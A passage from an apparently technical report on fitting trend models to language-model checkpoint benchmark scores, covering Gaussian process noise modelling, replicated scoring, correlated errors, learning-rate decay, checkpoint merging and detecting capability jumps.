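The scores count strongly against only one combination, a slow curve with little noise. With a length scale of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, the Gaussian process estimates that ability fell by 3.8 points after the middle checkpoint. With a length scale of 2 and a noise variance of 10, it estimates a rise of 0.2 points. The scores are only 1.4 times as likely under the first setting as under the second, so they can't show whether ability fell.

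Longer series can have the same problem. W3Cschool's *Gaussian process regression with noise-level estimation* gives an example where the likelihood has two peaks. At the first, the length scale is long and the noise level is high, so the model explains all the variation as noise. At the second, the length scale is shorter and the noise level is lower, so the curve explains most of the variation. The second peak is higher, but the software may stop at the first, depending on where the search starts. An analyst should therefore start the search from several places and report both fits if their likelihoods are close.

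Scoring more checkpoints helps, but slowly. *On identifiability and consistency of the nugget in Gaussian spatial process models* (Tang, Zhang and Banerjee, 2019) shows that, for a Matérn kernel of known smoothness, ever denser readings within a fixed range eventually determine the nugget, but not the curve's variance and length scale separately. With the Matérn 3/2 kernel, the readings determine these two parameters only through the ratio $\sigma_f^2/\ell^3$. Doubling the length scale and multiplying the variance by eight leaves this ratio unchanged, so scoring more checkpoints from the same stretch of training cannot reliably distinguish the two settings. The error in the estimated ratio shrinks only with the eighth root of the number of readings, so halving it takes 256 times as many.

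To divide the nugget into prediction noise and brief real changes, the analyst has to score the same checkpoint more than once, because denser checkpoints can't separate the two.

### Which replicates settle the question

The textbook chapter *Heteroskedasticity* calls replication "a pure look at noise", because the curve has the same value in every repeat. Five scores of one checkpoint, each on a new sample of questions, would usually be enough to tell a noise variance of 1 from one of 10. Their sample variance would be below 2.4 in 95 per cent of cases if the true variance were 1, and above 1.8 in 95 per cent of cases if it were 10.

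To find out why the middle checkpoint scored 56, the analyst should repeat different parts of the measurement:

| Check | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the middle checkpoint the same questions ten more times | The average drops to about 53 | Prediction noise |
| Score checkpoints saved just before and after it, with repeated answers | Only the middle one is high | A brief change in the weights |
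| Score checkpoints saved just before and after it, with repeated answers | The nearby ones are high too | A real movement of the curve |
| Give all three checkpoints new questions | The middle one no longer leads | An advantage on the original questions only |

Sampling ten answers to each question reduces the standard error of the fixed-test score to 0.55 points, which is small enough to distinguish a score of 53 from one of 56. The check on nearby checkpoints works only if the developer saved them. Otherwise, the developer would have to restart training from an earlier checkpoint and save more often.

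The trend model then needs a separate term for brief changes. *Efficient Gaussian Process Modeling for Large Replicated and Censored Data* (2026) gives all the replicates at one input the same hidden value and adds independent noise to each. For checkpoints, the hidden value can include a brief change, $w_i$, that belongs to checkpoint $i$ alone:

$$y_{ir} = f(t_i) + w_i + \varepsilon_{ir}$$

Here $y_{ir}$ is the $r$-th score of checkpoint $i$. Two scores of the same checkpoint share both $f(t_i)$ and $w_i$, while scores of different checkpoints are related only through the curve $f$.

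Leaving out $w_i$ does the most harm when each question has been answered many times. A hundred answers per question reduce the prediction variance from 3 to 0.03 squared points. Without $w_i$, a noise variance that small would force the fitted curve almost exactly through every score, so it would follow every brief change. With $w_i$ in the model, the effective noise variance is 1.03, so the curve can stay smooth. The run level is then $f(t_i)$, and the level of checkpoint $i$ is $f(t_i) + w_i$.

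*Replication or exploration?* (2017) notes that replicates can reduce the computing needed for a given number of observations. The analyst can average each checkpoint's repeated scores and enter the average as a single value with a correspondingly smaller noise variance. The standard calculation's time grows with the cube of the number of values, so entering ten separate scores per checkpoint would take about 1,000 times as long as entering the averages.

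### Errors that persist for several checkpoints

The brief changes discussed so far each affected only one checkpoint, but an error can also last for several. For example, if an Olmo 3 model's answer swing on BoolQ lasted for three checkpoints, it would move all three scores in the same direction. Analysts can also introduce correlated errors by smoothing the scores before fitting the curve. If each value is the average of five consecutive scores, neighbouring values share four scores, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

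Opsomer, Wang and Yang (2001) warn in *Nonparametric Regression with Correlated Errors* that correlated errors can break several popular methods for choosing the amount of smoothing automatically. One is cross-validation, which hides each score in turn, predicts it from the others and picks the setting with the smallest average prediction error. If neighbouring scores share an error, a curve that copies it will predict the hidden score well, so cross-validation favours settings that let the curve follow the noise.

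De Brabanter et al. (2011) demonstrated this in *Kernel Regression in the Presence of Correlated Errors*, using 200 evenly spaced readings of a known smooth curve. They added errors with increasing correlation between neighbours and used cross-validation to choose the bandwidth, the width of the window the smoother averages over. Bandwidth plays much the same role as a length scale. They also tried a corrected version of cross-validation.

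| Correlation between neighbouring errors | Bandwidth from ordinary cross-validation | Bandwidth from corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.14 | 0.034 | 0.12 |
| 0.37 | 0.0084 | 0.13 |
| 0.61 | 0.0072 | 0.13 |

The readings ran from 0 to 1, so a bandwidth of 0.09 covered 18 of them and a bandwidth of 0.0072 covered fewer than two. Correlated readings carry less information than independent ones, so the smoother should average over more of them, but ordinary cross-validation made it average over fewer. By De Brabanter and colleagues' formula for large samples, the bandwidth should be about a third wider with a correlation of 0.61 than with independent errors.

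Negatively correlated errors cause the opposite problem. They alternate above and below the curve, so the method overestimates the noise and smooths too much.

Maximum likelihood for a Gaussian process has the same weakness if the model assumes independent noise. Only the curve can make neighbouring scores move together in such a model, so maximum likelihood will fit a three-checkpoint swing with a short length scale.

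The corrected version hides a score's neighbours along with the score, so the curve can't be fitted to an error they share. To decide how many neighbours to hide, De Brabanter and colleagues first fit a rough curve with a kernel that gives no weight to the point it is estimating and little to the points closest to it. They then find how far apart two residuals (the gaps between the scores and the curve) must be before their correlation is no longer statistically significant. This kernel can't be used in a Gaussian process, because it would give the curve a variance of zero at every point.

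The correction may not work for a typical checkpoint series. The test for correlated residuals can detect a correlation of about 0.14 with 200 readings, but only correlations above about 0.36 with 30 checkpoints. In the simulation, a correlation of 0.37 was enough to shrink the bandwidth by a factor of ten. A short series can therefore pass the test even when its noise is correlated enough to distort the fit. Measuring the noise with replicates is safer than looking for correlation in the residuals.

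### Every checkpoint answers the same questions

The error from using the same questions for every checkpoint shifts the whole series up or down, so it doesn't make the curve too rough. It also can't be detected from the scores.

Wang argues that a training curve, which plots scores against training steps, is in theory an invalid guide to noise because its fluctuations reflect variation between answers and between checkpoints, but not between possible tests. A model that always gave the same answers and had almost stopped learning would produce a perfectly steady line. If it scored 50 per cent on a 500-question test, the choice of questions would still give that score a standard error of 2.24 percentage points.

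Wang accepts that training curves are useful in practice when prediction noise is much larger than data noise. In Wang's example, two training runs, A and B, started from the same checkpoint and answered the 500 questions of SWE-bench Verified, and B scored higher at every step. To see whether B would also score higher on other questions, Wang used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 500 questions at random from the test, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the scores.

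When the two runs got separate random draws, A often beat B, so the comparison was useless. When both got the same draws, B's lead had a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Wang then averaged each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints, which raised the z-score to 3.5.

That increase is about what the noise measurements imply. The standard error from data noise was about a sixth of that from prediction noise, so if the prediction variance is 1, the data variance is 1/36. Averaging five checkpoints reduces the total variance from 1.028 to 0.228, which should raise the z-score by a factor of 2.1, from 1.7 to 3.6. B's steady lead was therefore good evidence that B was better, even though the training curve did not measure data noise.

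This reasoning works only for comparing runs on the same questions, not for judging how accurately a single curve measures the general score.

### Too narrow for levels, too wide for differences

The running example, with 3 squared points of prediction noise and 2 of data noise, shows the size of the problem. Suppose 25 checkpoints all have the same true level and an analyst averages their scores. If the analyst treats all the noise as independent, the standard error is

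$$\sqrt{\frac{3 + 2}{25}} = 0.45 \text{ points}$$

But the checkpoints share the data noise, so averaging reduces only the prediction noise:

$$\sqrt{\frac{3}{25} + 2} = 1.46 \text{ points}$$

The nominal 95 per cent interval extends 0.9 points on each side of the average but would contain the general score only about 45 per cent of the time. With 100 checkpoints, the nominal standard error would be 0.22 points, but the actual standard error would still be 1.42.

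Differences between two checkpoints have the opposite problem. Treating all the noise as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{5 + 5} = 3.16$ points. If each question helps or hurts both checkpoints equally, the data noise cancels and the standard error is only $\sqrt{3 + 3} = 2.45$ points. An analyst who assumed independence would therefore require a difference of 6.2 points for significance when 4.8 would be enough. If the model had lost 5 points, the independent-noise test would detect the loss 31 per cent of the time and the correct test 53 per cent.

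The cancellation is rarely perfect, and this matters more as the prediction noise gets smaller. The next table compares the average score of several checkpoints from one part of a run with the average of the same number from a later part. The last column assumes that question effects are constant within each group and have a correlation of 0.9 between groups. This leaves data noise with a variance of 0.4 squared points, which adding checkpoints doesn't reduce.

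| Checkpoints in each group | Standard error assuming independent noise | Actual, constant question effects | Actual, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | 2.45 | 2.53 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.68 |

When the noise has a correlation of 0.9, intervals that assume independence are too wide for differences between groups of fewer than ten checkpoints and too narrow for larger groups. A Gaussian process with a long length scale averages over many checkpoints, so its interval for the rise across a whole run can be too narrow even though its interval for the difference between two individual scores is too wide.

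### Comparing answers question by question

The simplest remedy is to compare two checkpoints' marks on each question. Suppose that, of the 500 questions, the second checkpoint in the original example answered 90 correctly that the third got wrong, and the third answered 70 correctly that the second got wrong. They got the same result on the other 340. The difference is 20 questions, or 4 points, which matches the scores of 56 and 52. Wang gives the variance of the difference in terms of the two win rates, $q_A = 90/500$ and $q_B = 70/500$:

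$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{q_A + q_B - (q_A - q_B)^2}{500}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.32 - 0.0016}{500}} = 2.5 \text{ points}$$

The z-score is 1.6, compared with 1.3 under independent noise. The drop still isn't significant, but the evidence for it is stronger. This calculation doesn't assume constant question effects. If the two checkpoints were good at different questions, they would disagree on more of them, and the standard error would be larger.

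The method assumes that the questions are independent. Wang points out that the luck in a model's answers is independent across questions, but differences between training seeds can affect many questions together. Small weight changes may do the same. In the running example, where such changes have a variance of 1 squared point at each checkpoint, they could add 2 squared points to the variance of a difference in run level. The standard error would rise from 2.5 to 2.9 points. Scoring more checkpoints would remove this error, but asking more questions would not.

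Question-by-question comparisons also cover only two checkpoints, or two groups of checkpoints, at a time. The analyst has to change the trend model to get correct intervals for a whole curve.

### Adding a shared error to the trend model

The direct solution is to give the model an error that all the scores share. If $q$ is the effect of the chosen questions on the score, the model becomes

$$y_i = f(t_i) + q + \varepsilon_i$$

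In the running example, $q$ has a variance of 2 and $\varepsilon_i$ has a variance of 3. The covariance between two different scores is therefore $k(t_i, t_j) + 2$, and the variance of one score is $k(t_i, t_i) + 5$. The posterior formulas stay the same, except that the matrix of these variances and covariances replaces $\mathbf{K} + \sigma_n^2\mathbf{I}$.

For the scores 50, 56 and 52 and a length scale of 2, the change raises the standard deviation of the middle estimate from 1.4 to 1.8 points, because averaging with the neighbouring scores no longer removes the data noise. With a length scale of 0.5, the middle estimate barely depends on the neighbouring scores, so its standard deviation stays at 2.0, but the chance that the third checkpoint is worse than the second rises from 87 to 94 per cent because the difference between their scores is now less noisy.

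The variance of $q$ has to come from the pilot measurements. A series on one test contains a single value of $q$, which isn't enough to estimate a variance. An easy test also has the same effect on the series as a model that is better throughout, so the series contains almost no information for estimating the variance by maximum likelihood.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Target Tracking to Targeting Track*, developed a more general version for tracking moving objects with sensors whose errors persist over time. They fit a simple trend to the object's path, then model departures from the trend with one Gaussian process and the measurement noise with another. Independent noise is the special case in which the second process has no correlation over time. In their simulations of four manoeuvring targets, the method did better than existing Gaussian process trackers that had no separate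 trend and ignored the correlation in the noise.

For checkpoints, the second process could describe question effects that change slowly during training. One possible kernel for the noise is

$$k_q(t, t') = 2\exp\left(-\frac{|t - t'|}{L}\right)$$

When $L$ is very long, this is the same as the constant shared error. When $L$ is ten times the distance between two checkpoints, their question effects have a correlation of 0.9. But a slow change in the noise looks exactly like a slow change in ability. A tracking engineer can test a sensor separately to learn how its errors behave, while an evaluator has to learn this from the marks on individual questions.

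The analyst can use the pilot's repeated answers to estimate the paired data variance for each pair of pilot checkpoints, then convert each value to a correlation. In the running example, a paired data variance of 0.4 squared points gives a correlation of $1 - 0.4/(2 + 2) = 0.9$. On MATH500, with five answers per question, Wang found that failing to subtract the variance caused by randomness in the answers gave a typical error of 70 per cent, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

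### Questions that change at different rates

A question-level model uses the individual marks directly. It extends the one-parameter item response formula:

$$P(\text{checkpoint } i \text{ answers question } j \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(t_i) - b_j + u_j(t_i))}}$$

The difficulty $b_j$ is constant, while $u_j(t)$ lets question $j$ become easier or harder relative to the others during training. If every $u_j$ is zero, the shared error is constant on the log-odds scale. Question effects measured in percentage points still change, because the same improvement adds more points on questions near the middle of the model's range than on very easy or very hard ones.

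There is some evidence that questions improve at different rates. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) measured how quickly the gap between a model's score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong answer grew late in training. A measure of how variable the right answer was, compared with the wrong ones, predicted this growth strongly on MMLU and both parts of the ARC science test, weakly on PIQA, and not at all on HellaSwag or WinoGrande. Constant question effects therefore look like a poor assumption for MMLU and ARC. HellaSwag's questions could still improve at different rates for other reasons.

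With one answer per checkpoint and 25 checkpoints, each question has only 25 marks, which is too few to estimate its $u_j$ separately. A practical compromise is to assume that all the $u_j$ follow Gaussian processes with the same variance and length scale, and to estimate those two numbers from all 12,500 marks together. This shows how quickly questions usually drift without requiring a precise estimate for each one.

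Wang doubts that item response models work well when prediction noise is high, because a few answers can't reliably show which questions are informative. Hofmann and colleagues had better results, but they estimated the question properties from 102 other models and kept them fixed for the checkpoints. They then used the model to choose questions for each checkpoint. A question's information about ability is

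$$I = a_j^2\,p(1 - p)$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of answering correctly. For a discrimination of 1, the information is 0.25 when ability equals difficulty and 0.045 when the model is three units above it, so it would take more than five such easy questions to replace one well-matched question. In a simulated training run, the most informative HellaSwag questions changed from very easy ones at the start to very difficult ones at the end.

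Choosing questions this way made the curves much steadier. With 100 questions per benchmark, their total up-and-down movement was about 6 times the net change over the run, compared with 30 times for a competing method. The estimates also predicted models' ranks on related benchmarks slightly better, so the method wasn't just hiding real differences.

Adaptive question selection changes the noise because neighbouring checkpoints get mostly the same questions, while an early and a late checkpoint may have few in common. Error from the particular questions cancels when comparing nearby checkpoints but not distant ones. The smoothness of the curve is therefore a poor guide to the uncertainty in the total gain. The question difficulties are fixed using other models' results, so they may also be wrong for a half-trained model.

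Variation between training runs can also differ from question to question. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) measured it with eight seeds of the largest PolyPythias model at ten checkpoints each, and combined the checkpoints to get one noise estimate per question, which assumes that a question is equally noisy throughout training. The study also left out 36 per cent of the questions, mainly because the models' chances of answering them correctly were below 10 or above 90 per cent. A question can cross those limits as a model learns, so a noise estimate from the middle of a run may not hold at the end.

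## When progress is not smooth: jumps, plateaus and learning-rate changes

A stationary kernel with one length scale assumes that ability changes at about the same pace throughout training, but in real runs the pace can vary widely. The seven-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* model scored 23.5 on a group of mathematics tests after its main training on 5.9 trillion tokens. After another 100 billion tokens of carefully chosen data, it scored 59.8. If it started near zero, it gained about 4 points per trillion tokens in the first stage and 363 per trillion in the second. A length scale that suits the first stage would smooth away much of the second stage's rise, while one that suits the second would cause noise in the first to be mistaken for changes in ability.

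### How runs speed up, stall and jump

Some abilities appear early and then stop improving. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) examines 37 early checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model using probes, small classifiers that predict a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from the model's internal activity. Average probe accuracy reached about 0.95 by step 4,000 and stayed there for the next 32,000 steps.

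A model can keep learning while its score is flat. In the same model, the measured fragility of the probes' results kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that models on a plateau have often learned the easier parts of a task, such as the final carry in a long addition, before they suddenly learn the rest. On a benchmark that gives no partial credit, the score would stay flat and then jump.

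The best-known jump involves induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it (Olsson et al., 2022). *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured this ability in Pythia, a public family of small language models, by comparing how well each model predicted a random sequence the first and second time it appeared. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, repetition raised the probability of the correct token by about 2 per cent. At the next checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens, repetition raised that probability about 16,000-fold. The smallest model later lost part of the ability, so a jump isn't always permanent.

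The timing of a jump can depend on chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random seeds each, on single examples of tasks such as continuing a repeated pattern. The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a step that varied by seed. Copying the attention patterns (which earlier tokens the model draws on) from the later checkpoint into the earlier one gave the earlier one most of the ability it lacked.

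Benchmark curves can still be smooth, because a benchmark score combines the results of many questions. On a 500-question test, one newly solved question adds 0.2 points. An 8-point jump requires a net gain of 40 correct answers at about the same time, which is most likely when those questions depend on the same skill. Averaging over seeds also hides jumps. If ten runs each jump by 8 points at different checkpoints, their average climbs in ten steps of 0.8 points.

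### New data and new training methods

The jump in Olmo 3's mathematics score could have come from the new data or the lower learning rate, because the developers introduced both in the same stage. They also tried other data mixtures in that stage, each for 100 billion tokens. A mixture with no mathematics, programming or reasoning data gave a mathematics score of 27.5, and one with extra data from those subjects gave 60.8. The learning rate fell in both runs, so the 33-point difference must have come mainly from the data. The second mixture also gave scores about 8 points lower on a group of general multiple-choice tests, so the same change can move two benchmarks in opposite directions.

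The next stage trained the seven-billion-parameter model to handle longer documents, and its mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.4. A smooth curve through the three stages would round off the peak.

Later training changes a model again. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, first learned from worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of better and worse answers (preference tuning), and finally by reinforcement learning. The developers later extended the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300.

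| Test | Worked examples | Preference tuning | 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, general chat | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

IFBench scores rose by 20 points during the extension, while AlpacaEval scores fell by 5. A curve for the average of the three tests would show a steady rise but not the drop in chat performance.

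The change from the base model to the fine-tuned one is harder to interpret because the developers used different evaluation suites for the two models. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 43.8 to 95.6, but part of that rise may come from the change in evaluation.

### What a lower learning rate reveals

Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the learning rate, or step size, quickly at the start, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) this way on 25 trillion tokens. The rate stayed at its peak until 20 trillion tokens, then fell to a hundredth of the peak.

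Loss often drops sharply when the learning rate falls, even after a long period of slow improvement. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains this by comparing the loss landscape to a river valley. Each point in the valley is a possible setting of the model's weights, and its height is the loss. The river at the bottom slopes gently down, and lasting progress means moving downstream. At a high learning rate, the model moves downstream quickly but bounces between the steep hillsides, so its loss is higher than the river's. Lowering the rate lets it settle towards the river.

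Under simplifying assumptions, including a straight river, they proved that the expected loss during the constant-rate phase is approximately

$$\text{loss} \approx \text{loss at the river} + \frac{(d-1)\,\eta\,\sigma^2}{2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the gradient (the estimated slope of the loss) in each steep direction, before multiplication by the learning rate. The extra loss is proportional to the learning rate, so if bouncing adds 0.10 to the loss at the peak rate, it adds 0.001 at a hundredth of that rate. Lowering the rate by that much would therefore reduce the loss by 0.099 even if the model had moved no further downstream.

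Wen and colleagues tested this picture on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They took two checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate, at 20 and 25 billion tokens, and measured the loss of models whose weights lay on the straight line between them. The loss dipped in the middle, as expected if the checkpoints sit on opposite sides of a valley. When they instead lowered the learning rate after 20 billion tokens, the loss fell steadily along the line from the 20-billion-token checkpoint to the new one.

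A trend model fitted to the raw scores may therefore estimate the wrong curve. Users will get the model after the learning rate has fallen, so a developer usually wants to know how well each checkpoint would score after a similar decay. If the high learning rate lowers every score by 3 points, the raw scores still show the correct pace of progress, but they are 3 points too low. The trend will then seem to speed up when the learning rate falls.

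The most direct measurement is to branch off from a checkpoint, lower the learning rate and test the resulting model. This takes extra training for every point on the curve. It can also mislead if the decay starts at a bad time. Wen and colleagues found that starting the decay just after a sudden spike in loss left the final loss about 0.01 to 0.02 higher.

Averaging scores from before and during learning-rate decay mixes performance at a high rate with performance at a lower one. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies whether training on an artificial language first helps a model learn grammar. In one comparison, the method was ahead by 2.93 points at step 10,000 but behind by 0.28 when averaged over six checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 10,000. The learning rate fell only during the last 1,000 steps, so the lead at the end could be chance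 or a difference that appeared only at a low rate. Decaying the learning rate in several runs with different seeds would help show which.

### Merging weights to estimate the run's level

Another method, which takes less compute, is to average the weights of several recent checkpoints and test the merged model. In the river-valley picture, the average of checkpoints on opposite hillsides lies nearer the river.

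Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, showed why this resembles lowering the learning rate. Suppose $\theta_0$ is the first checkpoint in the group and $g_i$ is the total update between checkpoints $i-1$ and $i$. Each later checkpoint equals $\theta_0$ minus all the updates so far, so the average of four checkpoints is

$$\frac{\theta_0 + \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3}{4} = \theta_0 - \tfrac{3}{4}g_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}g_2 - \tfrac{1}{4}g_3$$

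The later updates count for less, as they would if the learning rate had fallen linearly. The match is only approximate, because a model trained at a lower rate would have had different weights during training and so received different updates.

Merging checkpoints raised scores substantially in several large runs. On HumanEval, a programming test, *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports gains from 31.1 to 36.6 for one ByteDance model and from 54.3 to 61.6 for a larger one. NVIDIA's merged models beat single checkpoints by 2 to 4 points on the average of 12 benchmarks while the learning rate was constant. NVIDIA tried three merging windows each time and reported the best result, which would slightly overstate the gain. The gap between merged and single checkpoints closed as the learning rate fell, as it should if merging and decay remove the same bouncing.

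Tian and colleagues also compared merged models with real decay runs that started after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens. Merging four checkpoints from a 100-billion-token window closely matched decaying the learning rate over 100 billion tokens. This is good evidence that merging can estimate the score after a short decay, but the evidence is weaker for long decays, since NVIDIA found that merging over 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens gave no improvement over decayed checkpoints.

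Merging can also fail early in training. After 204 billion tokens, ByteDance's merges of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored below the single checkpoint. The weights were still changing quickly, so the average included checkpoints with much less training.

Olmo 3's merged model scored higher than either of the two models it came from, so averaging scores cannot replace averaging weights. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) also considers a third option, combining the checkpoints' outputs on each question. This avoids any damage from averaging weights, but the evaluator has to run every checkpoint.

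Merging checkpoints usually gives a steadier score curve. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently scores rose during training, where 1 means that each checkpoint scored higher than the one before. Merging four checkpoints raised this figure from 0.24 to 0.75 on RACE, a reading test, but lowered it from 0.25 to 0.20 on MMLU. The measure counts every fall as instability, so a method that hid a real decline would also raise the figure.

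An analyst who fits a curve to the scores of merged checkpoints should merge non-overlapping groups, because overlapping groups give correlated errors, just as overlapping averages of scores do. Merging also does not remove prediction noise or data noise.

### What smoothing does to a jump

Suppose a model's true score rises by 8 points between two checkpoints and then stays level. The random-walk filter with an update weight of 0.36 moves only 36 per cent of the remaining distance at each checkpoint. After $n$ checkpoints, its estimate has moved on average by

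$$8\left(1 - 0.64^n\right)$$

The table compares this running estimate with the one that the same model gives later, when it can also use the scores that follow.

| Checkpoint | True change | Running estimate | Estimate using later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-last before the jump | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Last before the jump | 0 | 0 | 3.1 |
| First after the jump | 8 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Second after | 8 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
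| Fourth after | 8 | 6.7 | 7.2 |

At the first checkpoint after the jump, the running estimate is 5.1 points too low on average, while its 95 per cent interval extends only 2.6 points each way. A safety team that relied on it could miss a new dangerous ability for several checkpoints. The later estimate, by contrast, starts rising before the jump, so a report written afterwards could wrongly suggest that there had been a warning.

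Shortening the length scale reduces this problem but creates the opposite one. The next table is for a checkpoint in the middle of a long series, with length scales measured in checkpoints. It uses a squared-exponential kernel with the prior variance of 25 and noise variance of 5 from the three-checkpoint example.

| Length scale | Estimated rise across a true 8-point jump | Typical false movement between neighbours in a flat run |
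|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.5 | 6.6 points | 2.6 points |

Maximum likelihood may shorten the length scale for the whole run to fit one real jump. With the short length scale, the estimated curve of a model that isn't changing would typically include a move of nearly 6 points somewhere in 30 checkpoints.

### Stretching the axis and correcting for the learning rate

The simplest remedy for changes in learning speed is to stretch the horizontal axis where the model learns quickly. A logarithmic axis stretches the start of a run but compresses the end, which makes the problem worse there. For Olmo 3's mathematics scores, the analyst could count each token in the second stage as 90 tokens from the first, which would make the average speed about equal in the two stages. This needs only one extra number per stage, which should come from an earlier run, because choosing it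 from the same scores and then treating it as certain makes the intervals too narrow. Stretching can't help with a jump between two neighbouring checkpoints, since there are no scores in between to spread out.

The river-valley theory suggests another axis. It predicts that the distance a model moves downstream is proportional to the sum of the learning rates over all its steps, so this sum, $\tau$, could replace the step count. The bouncing then needs its own term:

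$$y_i = f(\tau_i) - c\,\frac{\eta_i}{\eta_{\max}} + \varepsilon_i$$

The number $c$ is how many points too low the model's scores are at the peak learning rate. If $c$ is 3, the scores are 1.5 points too low at half the peak rate and almost correct at a hundredth of it. The theory is about loss, so the analyst should check the further assumption that accuracy changes in proportion.

Scores from the constant-rate phase can't determine $c$, because a penalty that is the same at every checkpoint looks like lower ability. The decay phase may not determine it either, because NVIDIA switched to a higher-quality data mixture at 20 trillion tokens, exactly when the learning rate began to fall. Scoring merged and single models at several checkpoints before the switch would give a separate estimate of $c$.

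### Adding a break at a known event

Developers know when they changed the data or the training method, so they can allow a jump there. Let $J(t)$ be 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The new kernel is

$$k_{\text{new}}(t, t') = k(t, t') + s^2 J(t)\,J(t')$$

The extra term shifts every point after the event by the same unknown amount, which has a prior standard deviation of $s$. The original kernel still describes gradual change before and after it.

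Suppose $s$ is 10 points, the noise variance is 5 and the curve is otherwise flat near the event. With one score on each side and an observed difference of 8 points, the estimated jump is 7.3 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0. With four scores on each side and the same difference between the means, the estimate is 7.8, with a standard deviation of 1.6. Allowing for a break therefore adds little uncertainty if the developer saves several checkpoints close to the event, but with only one score on each side, the size of the jump remains very uncertain.

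A switch to reinforcement learning may change the pace of learning as well as the level of capability. The analyst can then set the covariance between the two stages to zero and fit a separate curve to each. This is safer when the stages have little in common, but scores from one stage no longer help to estimate the other, so each stage needs enough checkpoints of its own.

### Searching for an unknown change point

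Analysts don't know in advance when a model will learn a skill, but they can estimate it by fitting the Gaussian process with a break at each possible position and comparing the likelihoods. Weighting each position by its likelihood and prior probability gives a distribution for when the jump happened. Unlike reporting only the best position, this also shows how uncertain the timing is.

Searching many positions makes false alarms more likely. The table shows how large an observed difference must be to be significant at the 5 per cent level, again with a noise variance of 5 and a curve that is otherwise flat. The last column corrects for the search by dividing the 5 per cent among 30 possible positions.

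| Scores on each side | Known position | Unknown position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 4 | 3.1 points | 5.0 points |

A search with one score on each side would find a true 8-point jump about one time in four. With four scores on each side, it would find the jump about 97 per cent of the time, but the team would have to wait for four checkpoints after the jump. Repeated answers and more frequent checkpoints would shorten the wait.

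Measurements inside the model could narrow the search for the change point. An induction head relies on an earlier component that attends to the previous token, and Howe found that this component formed first. In experiments with small models, the warning signal typically came 84 per cent of the way to the jump, so a signal at step 5,000 would suggest a jump near step 5,950. This could supply a prior for the change point's location, but only for skills with known precursors. When Howe built a language in which the precursor was useful for other reasons, it gave a false alarm in all ten models that couldn't learn the skill.

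### Letting the length scale and noise vary

If the pace changes gradually, the length scale can be a function of position, $\ell(t)$. Mark Gibbs derived a suitable kernel in 1997:

$$k(t,t') = \sigma_f^2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\ell(t)\,\ell(t')}{\ell(t)^2+\ell(t')^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(t-t')^2}{\ell(t)^2+\ell(t')^2}\right)$$

When the two length scales are equal, the kernel is the ordinary squared exponential. The correlation between neighbouring checkpoints is 0.14 if both length scales are 0.5 and 0.88 if both are 2. If one is 0.5 and the other is 2, the correlation is 0.54, so the curve changes gradually from flexible to stiff.

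This remedy needs the most data. A short series has barely enough data to estimate a single length scale, let alone one that varies throughout training. In practice, the analyst can use one length scale for early training and another for later training, with a gradual change between them, and take both values from earlier runs. Without earlier runs, the analyst should show the results for several plausible pairs of values.

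The noise can also change with the learning rate, because bouncing should make neighbouring checkpoints differ more when the rate is high. A simple assumption is that this part of the variance is proportional to the rate. In the running example, the noise variance on a fixed test would then fall from 3 + 1 = 4 squared points at the peak rate to 3.01 at a hundredth of it, which hardly matters. With 100 answers per question, however, it would fall from 1.03 to 0.04, and a model that used 1.03 throughout would smooth the final checkpoints far too much.

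To check the assumption, the developer must measure the variation between neighbouring checkpoints separately in the constant-rate and decay phases. Estimating each standard deviation to within about 20 per cent could take 50 checkpoints per phase. Collecting repeated answers at one checkpoint in each phase takes less compute, but measures only the prediction noise.

### How a misfit shows in the residuals

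The most useful residuals for spotting a jump are the gaps between each new score and the forecast made just before it. In the random-walk example, these gaps should have a standard deviation of 2.8 points and no pattern. The table shows the average gaps after a lasting 8-point jump and after a single score that was 8 points too high by chance.

| Checkpoint | Lasting jump | One lucky score |
|---|---|---|
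| First | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| Second | +5.1 | −2.9 |
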